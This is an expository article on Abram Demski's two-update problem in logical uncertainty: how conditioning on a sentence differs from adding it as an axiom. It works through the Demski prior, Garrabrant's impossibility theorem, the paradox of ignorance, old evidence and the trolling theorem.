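# Abram Demski's Two-Update Problem: Learning from Observations and Learning from Proofs

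## Two ways to take a new sentence into account

The two-update problem is a difficulty in the theory of logical uncertainty, which studies degrees of belief in mathematical statements. Someone who has assigned probabilities to such statements and then accepts a new one can revise the rest in two ways. One is to treat the new statement as an observation and condition on it, as in ordinary Bayesian statistics. The other is to add it to the axioms, as one would after seeing a proof, and recompute all the probabilities. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, found that the two methods gave different answers in every scheme they tried, although one would expect them to agree.

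### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what follows from what. A consequence must be at least as probable as the belief it follows from, so anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem, including those nobody will ever prove. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real reasoner has it. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) borrows an example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, an error that stood until 1903. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implies that 0 = 1.

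Even unlimited computing power would leave some doubts, because the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop of December 2013, describes a mathematician with a finite memory who is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) and of their simple consequences. This mathematician may be unsure of a statement because its proof runs through sentences that do not fit in memory, or because no proof or refutation exists. Probabilities are useful in both situations. A sentence that the axioms leave open can keep its probability forever, but the probability of a theorem with a long proof has to go to 1 once the proof is found.

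A theory, T, is a set of sentences taken as axioms. Sentences here are written in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, which has "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The empty theory, ∅, adds no axioms to those of logic. A logical prior, P_T, assigns a probability to every sentence φ of the language, starting from the theory T.

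The probabilities must be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of both probability and logic. Sentences that T proves get probability 1, sentences that T refutes get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) for any φ and ψ. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, expresses all of this as one condition: whenever T proves that exactly one sentence on a finite list is true, the probabilities on the list must sum to 1. A complete theory that extends T is a consistent way of marking every sentence of the language true or false without contradicting T. Gaifman proved in 1964, in a theorem that *Inductive Coherence* (2016) cites, that a coherent P_T distributes weight over these complete theories, and the probability of φ is the total weight of those in which φ is true.

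Coherence is a weak requirement. An assignment that puts all its weight on a single complete theory is coherent, but it is certain about every question the axioms leave open. So people who design logical priors usually also want them to be *non-dogmatic*, giving probability 1 only to what the axioms prove. They also want them to be *approximable*, which means that some program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is.

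In this picture, a Bayesian update on ψ replaces P(φ) with P(φ|ψ) = P(φ∧ψ)/P(ψ). This removes all the complete theories in which ψ is false and scales up the weights of the others proportionally so that they sum to 1 again.

### The Demski prior

Demski's 2012 paper built a logical prior out of random sentences. It starts from no axioms at all, but the construction extends to any consistent theory T:

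1. Begin a list with the axioms of T.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
3. If the sentence contradicts what is already on the list, discard it. Otherwise add it.
4. Go back to step 2, and never stop.

The probability P_T(φ) is the chance that φ ends up on the list. Demski draws the sentences from a simple random grammar that picks each symbol with some fixed probability, while Hahn gives a sentence of length n the weight 2^(-n). The exact weights matter little for the argument, as long as every sentence has some chance of being drawn.

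The process never stops, but it settles any particular question after finitely many draws, because φ or ¬φ eventually gets onto the list. The result is coherent because a provable sentence never contradicts anything consistent, so step 3 never blocks it and it is eventually drawn and added, while step 3 always blocks a refutable sentence. Once a sentence is on the list, nothing that contradicts its consequences can be added, so the consequences are eventually added too. The prior is also non-dogmatic, since any sentence consistent with T might be drawn first and so has a probability above zero.

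Step 3 is the only step that no computer can carry out as written. A program can find contradictions that depend only on "and", "or" and "not" by writing out the truth table. An assignment that respects only this much logic is called *propositionally coherent*. When sentences contain quantifiers, a long enough search will find any contradiction that exists, but the search runs forever if there is none, and no general method can tell whether a search that is still running will eventually succeed.

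Demski got around this with a sampling program that, in round t, starts with an empty list and draws sentences. After each draw it spends t units of time looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the last sentence and draws again. Once φ or ¬φ has been drawn and kept, the program adds one to that sentence's tally and starts the next round. Any given contradiction takes a finite time to find, so the chance of missing one approaches zero as t grows, while the chance of drawing a consistent list does not shrink. The share of rounds that end in φ therefore converges on P_∅(φ). But a list that has shown no contradiction for a million rounds may still contain one whose shortest proof is longer than any search so far, so the estimates have no error bars.

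Three years earlier, in *prior over assertions*, a message to an online discussion group, Demski (2009) had worried that a prior over logical theories might never converge. A theory can yield predictions for a long time and then turn out to be inconsistent, so that all the weight it added to those predictions must be removed. The construction converges anyway because this can happen to a given theory only once.

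### Conditioning on a sentence and assuming it

Suppose a reasoner starts with P_∅ and then comes to accept ψ. The Bayesian update gives φ the probability P_∅(φ|ψ). But the Demski prior also takes a list of axioms, so the reasoner could instead add ψ to that list before the first draw and run the process from the start. We call this the logical update. More generally, the reasoner may accept a theory T instead of a single sentence. The two-update problem is that P_T(φ) need not equal P_∅(φ|T).

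Both updates produce coherent assignments, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The logical update is coherent by construction, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that conditioning on any sentence of positive probability also yields a proper probability on sentences. Both updates make ψ and everything that follows from it certain, and they differ only in the probabilities they give to sentences that ψ leaves open.

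It had been natural to treat assuming an axiom and conditioning on it as the same operation. Hahn, for example, writes that as the mathematician assumes new axioms, beliefs should change by Bayes' rule, and the first item on the workshop's wish list was a prior for which one could quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.

Demski and Garrabrant appear to have worked on the mismatch in the autumn of 2014, before turning to other questions. It began as an observation about Demski's own prior, and they then kept finding it in the alternatives. Demski wrote it up a year later in three numbered posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, an online forum for technical research of this kind. MIRI (2015) listed "The Two-Update Problem" among the forum's new posts on 14 September. Garrabrant's post on conditional probability, dated 2 September, belongs to the same series,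 as does a later post on monotonicity, apparently also his. Paul Christiano, then a student at UC Berkeley, had already met the difficulty in another form, the "paradox of ignorance", in a paper that MIRI announced in June 2014 (*New report*, 2014).

### A small example

A simplified version of the prior, made up for illustration, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose A and B are unrelated sentences, and the process draws only from A, ¬A, B and ¬B, with equal weight.

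Starting from the empty theory, the first draw settles whether A or B is true, and a later draw settles the other. Ignoring repeats and rejected draws, there are eight possible runs: A then B, A then ¬B, ¬A then B, ¬A then ¬B, and the same four pairs in reverse order. Each run has probability 1/8. Two runs lead to each combination of truth values, so each combination has probability 1/4, and A and B behave like two fair coins.

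Suppose the reasoner now learns A∨B, that at least one of the two is true. The Bayesian update deletes the two runs that ended in ¬A∧¬B, leaving six equally likely runs. A is true in four of them and A∧B in two, so A has probability 2/3 and A∧B has probability 1/3.

The logical update puts A∨B on the list first and restarts the process. If the first draw is A or B, the axiom is satisfied, and the other sentence is still equally likely to be true or false. If the first draw is ¬A, the process rejects ¬B whenever it comes up, so B must be added. Likewise, if the first draw is ¬B, A must be added. So A∧B comes only from runs that begin with A or B, and its probability is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. A∧¬B gets 1/8 from runs that begin with A and 1/4 from runs that begin with ¬B, for a total of 3/8. By symmetry, ¬A∧B also has probability 3/8.

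| | Empty theory | Conditioning on A∨B | A∨B as an axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A∧B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A∧¬B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| ¬A∧B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| ¬A∧¬B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/8 |

The two methods differ only in how they treat the two runs that would have ended in ¬A∧¬B. Conditioning discards both runs entirely, including their harmless first draws, and divides their weight evenly among the three remaining combinations. The axiom blocks only the second draw, which causes the contradiction. The run keeps its first draw and continues, so ¬A followed by a rejected ¬B becomes ¬A∧B. Under the axiom, none of these runs' weight goes to A∧B, because each run has already kept ¬A or ¬B.

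More generally, in the full Demski prior, where A∨B can itself be drawn, adding ψ as an axiom gives the same probabilities as conditioning on ψ being the *first* sentence drawn. The Bayesian update conditions on the broader event that ψ was added to the list at some point, whether early enough to constrain the other draws or so late that they had already settled it. The difference between the two answers depends on which case is more common.

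A case that Hahn describes for another purpose, and credits to Christiano, shows how much the two methods can differ. The case has 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated sentences and a statement that exactly 90 per cent of them are true. If the process must satisfy that statement from the start, it flips a fair coin for each sentence it comes to until it has used up the permitted 10 per cent of falsehoods, after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences. All the rest must then be true. Short sentences tend to come up first, so those with short names get a probability of about 1/2 and most of the others get a probability near 1. If the process could draw only these sentences and their negations, conditioning on the statement would give each sentence a probability of exactly 0.9.

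Hahn reports the figure of 1/2 as the result of conditioning in the full prior, which is also plausible. Fair coins almost never land 90 per cent heads over 10¹⁰⁰ flips. A run is vastly more likely to have drawn the 90 per cent statement, or something that implies it, near the beginning, so such runs make up nearly all of those that survive the conditioning. Here the two updates give nearly the same bad answer.

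### Learning from a proof

*The Two Update Problem Part 2*, Demski's second post, opens with a version of the mismatch in which nobody adds an axiom, which suggests that the problem is more than a matter of where one puts ψ in the notation. A reasoner with a computer never has P_T itself, only a current estimate of it, and the estimate changes whenever the search finds a new proof. That change does not look like a Bayesian update either.

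The sampling program shows why. Suppose A∨B in the small example is a theorem with a long proof. Until the search reaches the proof, the program accepts lists that contain both ¬A and ¬B, and its estimate for A stays near 1/2. Once the time limit is long enough, the program detects the contradiction, removes the last sentence, keeps the one before it and draws again. From then on, the estimate for A drifts towards 5/8. A reasoner who started from the same fair coins and observed that A∨B is true would move to 2/3. Finding a proof has the same effect as adding an axiom, because in both cases the process rejects a draw and continues the run. Demski thought the two versions were one problem, though the version about proofs is harder to state formally.

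Only this prior has the removal step, but Demski and Garrabrant found some non-Bayesian step for absorbing proofs in each of the priors they considered. One was a revision of the Demski prior that they had developed with Benja Fallenstein. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* describes each draw in that revision as a whole set of sentences, listed by a randomly chosen computer program. The process keeps the set if it is consistent with the axioms and with the earlier draws. Rejecting a set still leaves the earlier ones in place, and *The Two Update Problem Part 3* confirms that adding a sentence as an axiom still differs from updating on it. Demski was not satisfied with the obvious repair, defining P_T(φ) as P_∅(φ|T), because of the version of the problem about proofs. Even with no axioms, a program that estimates P_∅ still has to take in proofs of purely logical truths.

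## Testing whether the difference matters

Defining P_T(φ) as P_∅(φ|T) is an easy fix for the mismatch, but it doesn't address the version of the problem that involves proofs. It also works only for finite theories, whose axioms form a single sentence when joined with "and". A non-dogmatic prior gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, so P_∅(φ|T) is always defined when T is finite and consistent.

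Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it includes a separate axiom of induction for each property that its language can express. No single sentence can join them all, and the probability that they are all true may be zero, in which case applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero.

### A theorem about conditional probability

Garrabrant looked at what happens when infinite theories are allowed. His post of September 2015 considers a function P(s|T) that takes any consistent theory T, finite or infinite, and a sentence s, and returns the probability of s given T. He asks three things of it:

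1. For each T, the probabilities P(s|T) are coherent.
2. For any sentences s and r, P(s∧r|T) = P(s|T∪{r}) × P(r|T).
3. For any theories R and T such that s implies all of T, P(s|R) ≤ P(s|R∪T).

Condition 3 means that adding consequences of s to the axioms never makes s less probable. Condition 2 is the textbook rule for the probability of "and", except that r appears on the right as a new axiom. Dividing both sides by P(r|T) gives P(s|T∪{r}) = P(s∧r|T)/P(r|T), with the logical update on the left and the Bayesian update on the right, so condition 2 requires the two updates to agree. They disagree in the A∨B example. With s = A and r = A∨B, the left side of condition 2 is 1/2 and the right side is 3/4 × 5/8 = 15/32.

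Garrabrant proved that no function meets all three conditions and is also non-dogmatic. The proof builds an infinite theory that drives the probability of one sentence to zero without ever refuting it. Start with the empty theory, T₀, and a sentence s that logic neither proves nor refutes. At stage n, pick a sentence r such that T_n proves neither s→r nor s→¬r. There are now two ways for s to be true, s∧r and s∧¬r, and at least one of them has no more than half of the probability of s. Suppose it is s∧r. Then add s→r to the theory, so that s can only be true in the less likely way. (If s∧¬r is the less likely one, add s→¬r instead.)

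To see what this does to s, note that s∧(s→r) is equivalent to s∧r, while ¬s∧(s→r) is equivalent to ¬s, because an implication with a false premise is true. Condition 2 then gives two equations:

P(s∧r|T_n) = P(s→r|T_n) × P(s|T_{n+1})

P(¬s|T_n) = P(s→r|T_n) × P(¬s|T_{n+1})

Dividing the first by the second cancels the common factor. The new odds of s against ¬s are P(s∧r|T_n)/P(¬s|T_n), which is at most half the old odds. If s starts at 1:1, ten such axioms bring it down to 1:1024 or lower. (The trolling theorem, which comes up in the next section, uses a similar halving.)

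Let T_∞ contain the axioms added at every stage. Since ¬s proves each of them, condition 3 makes ¬s at least as probable given T_∞ as at any finite stage, so its probability given T_∞ must be 1. But T_∞ does not prove ¬s. A proof could use only finitely many axioms, so some T_n would already prove ¬s, which the choice of r at each stage rules out. The only other possibility is that s had probability 1 from the start, which would also be dogmatic.

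The theorem is about a single function of two arguments, but it also applies to a family of logical priors if one reads P(s|T) as P_T(s). It then implies that any non-dogmatic family that meets conditions 1 and 3 must break condition 2, so its two updates must sometimes disagree. The proof uses condition 2 only for adding one sentence to a finite theory, so the updates must disagree in at least one such case. The easy fix avoids disagreement for finite theories, but no extension of it to all infinite theories can be non-dogmatic and also satisfy condition 3.

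Garrabrant left open whether the theorem needs condition 3. In a comment, Charlie Steiner derived condition 3 from the other two. If s proves T, then s∧T is equivalent to s, so P(s|R∪T) = P(s|R)/P(T|R), which is at least P(s|R) because P(T|R) is at most 1. Garrabrant replied that this derivation works only when T is finite, but the proof needs condition 3 to go from T_n to T_∞. He suspected that the condition could not be dropped.

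Other commenters questioned how worrying the result is. The commenter orthonormal pointed out that T_∞ contains an infinite amount of what counts as evidence about s under the prior, so ending in certainty is not very surprising. János Kramár doubted that a good conditional probability has to accept every set of sentences as a theory. Building T_∞ requires comparing two exact probabilities at each stage, and if those probabilities can only be approximated, there may be no program that can list the resulting axioms.

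Benja Fallenstein replied with a version in which the choice of sentences is trivial. Add to arithmetic a new predicate Q with no axioms about it, and let s be Q(0) and r_n be Q(n+1). The only obstacle to listing T_∞ is then that the probabilities the prior assigns to sentences about Q are not computable. Fallenstein found this worrying in practice, since a theory of logical uncertainty should handle computations that take more resources than its own estimates do. But Fallenstein also noted that this makes the difficulty one of self-reference, as with a sentence stating that its own probability is below 1/2. Kramár's objection does limit what the theorem shows, because someone who needs only theories that a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic, might still find a prior whose two updates agree on all of them.

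### Monotonicity

A weaker test is whether the logical update moves probabilities in the right direction. A family of priors is *monotonic* if P_T(φ) ≤ P_{T∪S}(φ) whenever T proves that φ implies every sentence in S. The consequences of φ are its predictions, and φ should not lose probability when they turn out to be true. Monotonicity is a slightly stronger form of condition 3. Conditioning always passes the test, because it divides the probability of φ by a number no greater than 1.

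The Demski prior also passes. To see why, we can fix the infinite sequence of random draws in advance and run the process on it twice, once from T and once from T∪S. If the first run accepts everything in S, nothing it kept contradicts S, so starting with S makes no difference and both runs end in the same complete theory. If the first run rejects something in S, it also makes φ false, since φ implies all of S, while the second run may make φ true or false. So φ is true in the second run whenever it is true in the first, and its probability cannot fall.

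This also shows how weak the test is. When A∨B becomes an axiom in the small example, the probability of A∧B stays at exactly 1/4. Conditioning would raise it to 1/3, because the axiom rules out one of the three alternatives to A∧B, but monotonicity only requires that it not drop.

The Worst Case Bayes prior fails even this test. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* defines it by means of a scoring rule. Give each sentence φ a weight μ(φ), larger for shorter sentences, with the weights adding up to 1. If M is the complete theory that turns out to be correct, the score of an assignment P is

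Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) over the sentences true in M, plus Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ)) over the sentences false in M.

A perfect score is 0, and an assignment that gives every sentence 1/2 scores −1. Suppose an adversary who knows P picks M from the complete theories that extend T to minimize the score. The Worst Case Bayes prior is the assignment that scores highest against this adversary.

There is always exactly one such assignment. If two different assignments tied for best, taking the geometric mean of their odds for each sentence would give an assignment that beats their average score in every M. The best assignment is also coherent. If P(φ) differed from P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ), suitably adjusting the three numbers would raise the score by the same amount whatever the adversary picked. More generally, an assignment is coherent exactly when no change to it improves the score by at least some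 fixed amount in every M. The largest such improvement therefore measures how incoherent an assignment is, which is useful because real programs usually have to work with incoherent estimates.

The prior breaks monotonicity when A and B have large, equal weights, their four combinations have much smaller weights, and everything else has almost none. With no axioms, A and B each get probability about 1/2, and each combination gets about 1/4. When A∨B becomes an axiom, A and B must still have equal probabilities by symmetry. If both are 1/2, the total loss on the two sentences, ignoring their weights, is 2 bits whatever the adversary does. If both are 2/3, as conditioning would make them, the loss is about 1.17 bits when both sentences are true but 2.17 when only one is, and the adversary will choose the second case. So both stay near 1/2. But A∨B is now certain, so if A has probability 1/2,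 ¬A∧B must have the other half. By the same reasoning, A∧¬B also has about 1/2, which leaves almost nothing for A∧B. Its probability falls from about 1/4 to near 0 because one of its own consequences became an axiom. The prior's inventor abandoned it because of this failure, since the Demski prior shows that monotonicity is achievable.

Mixing up the two updates also led to a wrong verdict on the modified Demski prior, the revision that draws whole sets of sentences. An earlier post had objected to how this prior learns from random bits. *Modified Demski Prior Problem* withdrew the objection because the argument seemed to work if the bits were added as axioms but failed in the more natural case where the reasoner conditions on them. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* attributes the error to a failure to distinguish the two kinds of update. The mistake was understandable because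 the objection came out of a discussion of sequences whose bits follow from axioms the reasoner already has, and a reasoner would learn each of those bits from a proof.

### The paradox of ignorance

Monotonicity concerns the direction of a change in belief, while Christiano's 2014 paradox of ignorance concerns its size. According to the abstract published by MIRI, his report treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that realistic observations can be evidence about abstract mathematical facts. A computer's output, for instance, can be evidence about a theorem.

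Two agents want to know whether φ(x) holds for every number x, where a computer can check φ(x) for any given x. For example, φ(x) might mean that a certain program is still running after x steps. Both agents use the axioms of Peano arithmetic and the same definition of P, but one has far more computing power to approximate P. Both can also use a machine that reports whether φ(x) is true for any x they choose, though it takes longer for larger x. Suppose φ(x) does hold for every x, but the axioms cannot prove this.

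The weak agent asks about small numbers, gets quick answers, and treats each "yes" as evidence for the general claim. The strong agent has already proved φ(x) for all the small numbers, so it gives those statements probability 1 and the machine's answers about them don't change its beliefs. It has to wait for slow answers about large numbers, so its extra computing power seems to have made it a worse learner.

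This need not happen if proving a case raises the probability of the general claim as much as observing it would. The strong agent would then have gained the same confidence earlier, from its proofs. The paradox therefore depends on the two-update problem, and the small example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A∨B is a consequence of A∧B. An agent that observes A∨B raises its probability for A∧B from 1/4 to 1/3, while an agent that proves A∨B keeps it at 1/4. Demski did not regard the story as a formal proof, and Christiano suggested several ways to avoid the paradox. Still, *The Two Update Problem Part 2* gives the story as the reason to be wary of non-Bayesian updates. Without it, one could accept that learning from proofs follows different rules.

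Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued in a later forum post, *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, that the strong agent may be right to be less confident. It may know other reasons why φ holds for the small numbers, which compete with the general claim as explanations. Statisticians call this "explaining away". For example, wet grass suggests rain, but much less strongly once one learns that the sprinkler was on. If the weak agent learned of these other reasons, it should lower its confidence too.

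One commenter granted this only when the other reasons have something in common that stops applying to larger numbers. If each small case has its own unrelated explanation, it is a bigger coincidence each time another one comes out true, and that should raise confidence in the general claim. Another commenter thought that the strong agent's only "reasons" were its direct computations of φ(x), which should count in favour of the general claim unless someone had picked the cases to mislead. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that he had meant evidence other than the computations, and agreed that true instances should raise confidence in the general claim even for an agent who knows the other reasons. He thereby conceded most of the point, because the strong agent in Christiano's story has only its computations.

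Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted the credence in the general claim not to depend on the order in which facts arrive, and proposed using the Shapley value, which averages the change a fact makes over every possible order of the facts. But Shapley values add up to the total change in belief, so they only divide that change among the facts and can't add a change that the prior didn't produce.

In the first reply, the commenter also examined what it takes to build the strong agent's prior. Suppose that the weak agent gives the general claim probability 1/2 and thinks that, if the claim is false, each case is a fair coin flip. After two true cases it moves to 4/5. The strong agent is certain of both cases but still gives the general claim 1/2. It cannot have got there by conditioning on the two cases, since that would have taken it to 4/5 as well. It must have weakened the link between the cases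 and the general claim, so according to its own prior it has nothing to learn from them. The commenter took this as some support for the view that there is no paradox, but remained unconvinced. It seemed important to the commenter that a better prior can lead to worse beliefs later, and they asked whether this can happen under a *proper* scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities.

A more accurate prior can lead to less accurate beliefs after an update, even without logical uncertainty. Suppose that exactly one of X, Y and Z is true, and that it is X. One prior gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The first is more accurate by the logarithmic rule, which scores the probability given to the truth. But when both are updated on Z being false, the first gives X about 0.44 and the second gives it 0.75. A single reasoner can even lose accuracy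 by learning something true. *Decreasing accuracy through learning* points out that conditioning on a truth usually raises the probability of some falsehoods too, and the net effect can be negative on popular measures that add up a score for every proposition. Christiano's case is odd because the worse learner got its prior from the better learner's just by thinking for longer.

### Old evidence

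Philosophers of science call a similar difficulty the problem of old evidence. Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a Bayesian cannot account for how such evidence supports a theory. If the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(e|h) = 1 for any hypothesis h that is not ruled out. Bayes' rule then gives P(h|e) = P(h), so the evidence does not raise the theory's probability.

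The usual reply is to judge every hypothesis on all the evidence, as if they had all been there from the start. Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* explains why this is harder for mathematics. When hypotheses are judged on old evidence, anyone can cheat by publishing a "theory" that just lists the known observations. For empirical claims, a prior that favours short theories deals with this, because each bit of data hidden in a theory makes it longer, and the penalty for that length exactly cancels the gain from predicting the bit. But a "theory" of the prime numbers can hide an ordinary method for calculating primes, which is so short that the prior does not penalise it. Demski treats the paradox of ignorance as a version of the same problem in which the old evidence is part of the prior itself. There was never a time when a hypothesis could have predicted that evidence, so treating all the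 hypotheses as present from the start does not help.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traced the problem to logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident when he discovered that his equations implied the anomaly. That implication is a logical fact, so a logically omniscient reasoner would have known it as soon as the equations were written down. Garber concluded that even a theory of learning from experience needs an account of learning logical truths.

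Garber compared two such accounts, which closely resemble Demski's two updates. In the "conditionalization model", a reasoner who learns that h implies e conditions on that fact. In the "evolving probability model", the reasoner sets P(e|h) to 1 and then changes other beliefs as needed to restore coherence. Garber rejected the second model, partly because it gives little guidance. There are many ways to restore coherence, and some raise the probability of h while others lower it. The Demski prior does not have this defect, since its sampling process fixes every probability once the new axiom is in place, but the resulting probabilities may still be poor, as the A∧B case shows.

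Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the problem of old evidence. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, criticises an attempt to combine Garber's approach with the idea of removing the old evidence from the scientist's beliefs. Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, proposes instead that a person's beliefs come in separate fragments. Garber himself relaxed logical omniscience while keeping a form of coherence. The conditionalization model requires the reasoner to start out unsure of logical truths, because conditioning on one that already has probability 1 changes nothing.

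## Attempts to make learning a proof a Bayesian update

Demski's plan for eliminating the second update resembles Garber's conditionalization model. It starts with a prior that ignores logic and so gives some probability to inconsistent combinations of truth values. Each proof rules out some of these combinations, and the reasoner can condition on it like any other observation, so a separate logical update would be unnecessary. The difficulty is finding a prior that still gives sensible probabilities after conditioning on proofs.

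### Priors that ignore logic

The simplest candidate in *The Two Update Problem Part 2* decides whether each sentence is true or false by an independent fair coin flip. When the theorem prover finds that φ implies ψ, the reasoner deletes the case where φ is true and ψ is false. If no earlier proof has involved ψ, this removes half the weight of φ and none of the weight of ¬φ, so the odds of φ halve. Similarly, a proof that φ follows from a sentence not involved in any earlier proof doubles the odds of φ.

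There are infinitely many proofs of both kinds, because for every ψ, φ implies φ∨ψ and φ∧ψ implies φ. The odds of φ therefore keep halving and doubling, and its probability can converge only to 0 or 1. If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, the order of the proof search determines which. Demski concluded that the coins were too crude, since each new proof involving φ should change its probability less than the one before.

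Solomonoff's prior, a standard tool in the theory of induction, has much more structure. It feeds random bits to a universal computer and treats the output as a sequence of predictions, so here the nth output bit can stand for the truth value of the nth sentence. But the logically consistent outputs have a total probability of zero. If some program always turned random bits into a consistent assignment, feeding it only 1s would produce a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do. So conditioning on logical consistency means dividing by zero. Demski expected that taking limits instead would bring back the problem with the coins.

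Fallenstein suggested giving the computer a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. With an oracle, a machine can work out which statements follow from others, so consistent assignments get positive probability and conditioning on logic is straightforward. But the prior becomes, in effect, a mixture of all the approximable priors, and that mixture is not itself approximable.

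*The Two Update Problem Part 3* looks for machines of intermediate power. An ordinary program cannot decide every sentence in order, but it can list theorems as it finds them. So one can let random machines list sentences and eliminate those whose lists turn out contradictory. This converges, but some machines list neither X nor ¬X, so the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Drawing more machines to fill the gaps leads to the modified Demski prior, which again has two updates. These priors also learn badly, because a machine that lists nothing about the hard cases is never penalized for a wrong answer.

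The last idea in that post was the *backup machine*, which can revise its output. Each place on the output tape has a mark, and the machine may change a place only while its mark is 0. Changing it sets that mark to 1 and resets the marks of all later places to 0. Every place can therefore change only a limited number of times, so the output converges, although nobody can tell when it has. Such a machine can start by calling every sentence true and revise its answers as a search turns up contradictions. Consistent assignments thus get positive probability without an oracle. Demski thought this would solve the two-update problem if the prior remained approximable after conditioning on logic, but had not established whether it does.

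### Conditioning on provability

Demski's next prior, in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, avoids the infinite search for contradictions by checking only for simple ones. Like the original Demski prior, it draws random sentences and keeps the consistent ones, but it tests consistency with a weak logic called GLS. This logic covers "and", "or" and "not", plus the operator □, where □x means that Peano arithmetic proves x. It treats everything else, including the quantifiers, as opaque. A program can always decide whether a set of sentences is consistent in GLS, so it can compute the prior to within any chosen error.

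GLS includes the law □x→x, which means that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Conditioning on □x therefore makes x certain. If x is an implication φ→ψ, conditioning on □x removes every case in which φ is true and ψ is false. The reasoner thus learns a proof by an ordinary Bayesian update on the statement that a proof exists. This would not work in GL, the more usual provability logic. GL contains only what Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. □x is therefore consistent with ¬x in GL, and learning that x is provable need not make x certain.

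Demski called these updates "naturalistic" because they do not depend on where the proof comes from. A proof is evidence for □x whether it comes from the reasoner's own theorem prover or a machine across the room, which removes the paradox of ignorance. But Demski later noted in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) that the prior allows cases in which the reasoner will have a proof of x and □x is false. Something outside the prior has to connect having a proof with provability.

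The prior also did not account for failed proof searches, although a long, unsuccessful search for a proof of x should make x less likely. Demski sketched a version to address this, using statements of the form "x has a proof of length at most n", but did not show that it could remain computable. A more serious question was whether the probabilities would converge as more proofs were found.

### The trolling theorem

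*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), also by Demski, shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove, and in what order, can push the reasoner's beliefs almost anywhere without saying anything false. The result for GLS grew out of a simpler one, due mainly to Garrabrant, about a reasoner who conditions on the theorems themselves.

Let P be a computable, propositionally coherent assignment that gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic probability zero, and let x be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then conditioning on some sequence of theorems brings P(x) arbitrarily close to 0, and conditioning on another brings it arbitrarily close to 1.

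The first step is to find a theorem t with P(t|x) ≤ 1/2. Suppose there were none. Every theorem would then have a conditional probability above 1/2, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program that computes P(s|x) for any sentence s could separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences.

No program can do that. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences would yield a sentence g that is true exactly when the program puts g in the refutable pile. Peano arithmetic can verify any finite computation, so it proves g if the program puts g in the refutable pile and refutes g if the program puts it in the other. The program has misplaced g either way. (If the program can compute P only to within a small error, the argument needs a bound slightly above 1/2, which makes the steps below slightly smaller.)

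Now let the reasoner condition on x→t, which is a theorem because t is one. By the same equivalences as in Garrabrant's proof about conditional probability, the new odds of x are

P(x∧t)/P(¬x) = P(t|x) × P(x)/P(¬x) ≤ ½ × P(x)/P(¬x).

The odds of x have at least halved. The new assignment meets the same conditions as the old one, so another theorem will at least halve them again. Twenty theorems take x from even odds to less than one in a million. Driving ¬x down in the same way drives x up. If the prior also gives positive probability to every sentence that the axioms do not refute, neither method ever settles an undecidable x, and a troll can alternate between them forever.

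Here each added sentence is already a theorem, whereas in the proof about conditional probability the added sentences were new axioms. The halving still works because a computable assignment always fails to reflect some consequences of x, and each newly revealed consequence looks like one more way for x to be wrong. Demski compares this to someone who trusts the axiom of choice less after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, according to which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

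The odds of x can go to zero even without a malicious troll. Suppose a program lists all the theorems y₁, y₂, … and presents x→y₁, x→y₂, …. After n steps the odds of x are P(x∧y₁∧…∧y_n)/P(¬x). Any computable, propositionally coherent assignment gives probability zero to the theorems all being true, so these odds go to zero. An agent's own theorem prover might work through proofs in an order like this, and Demski worried more about agents trolling themselves than about an outside adversary.

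Not every order of proofs is harmful. One commenter observed that if the prover always found the matching proof for ¬x right after the one for x, the probability might only fluctuate within a range. Demski still hoped for convergence over some broad class of orders. The result matters even if beliefs about undecidable sentences hardly do, because the theorem also applies to sentences that the reasoner will later prove or refute. The reasoner could be badly wrong about those in the meantime.

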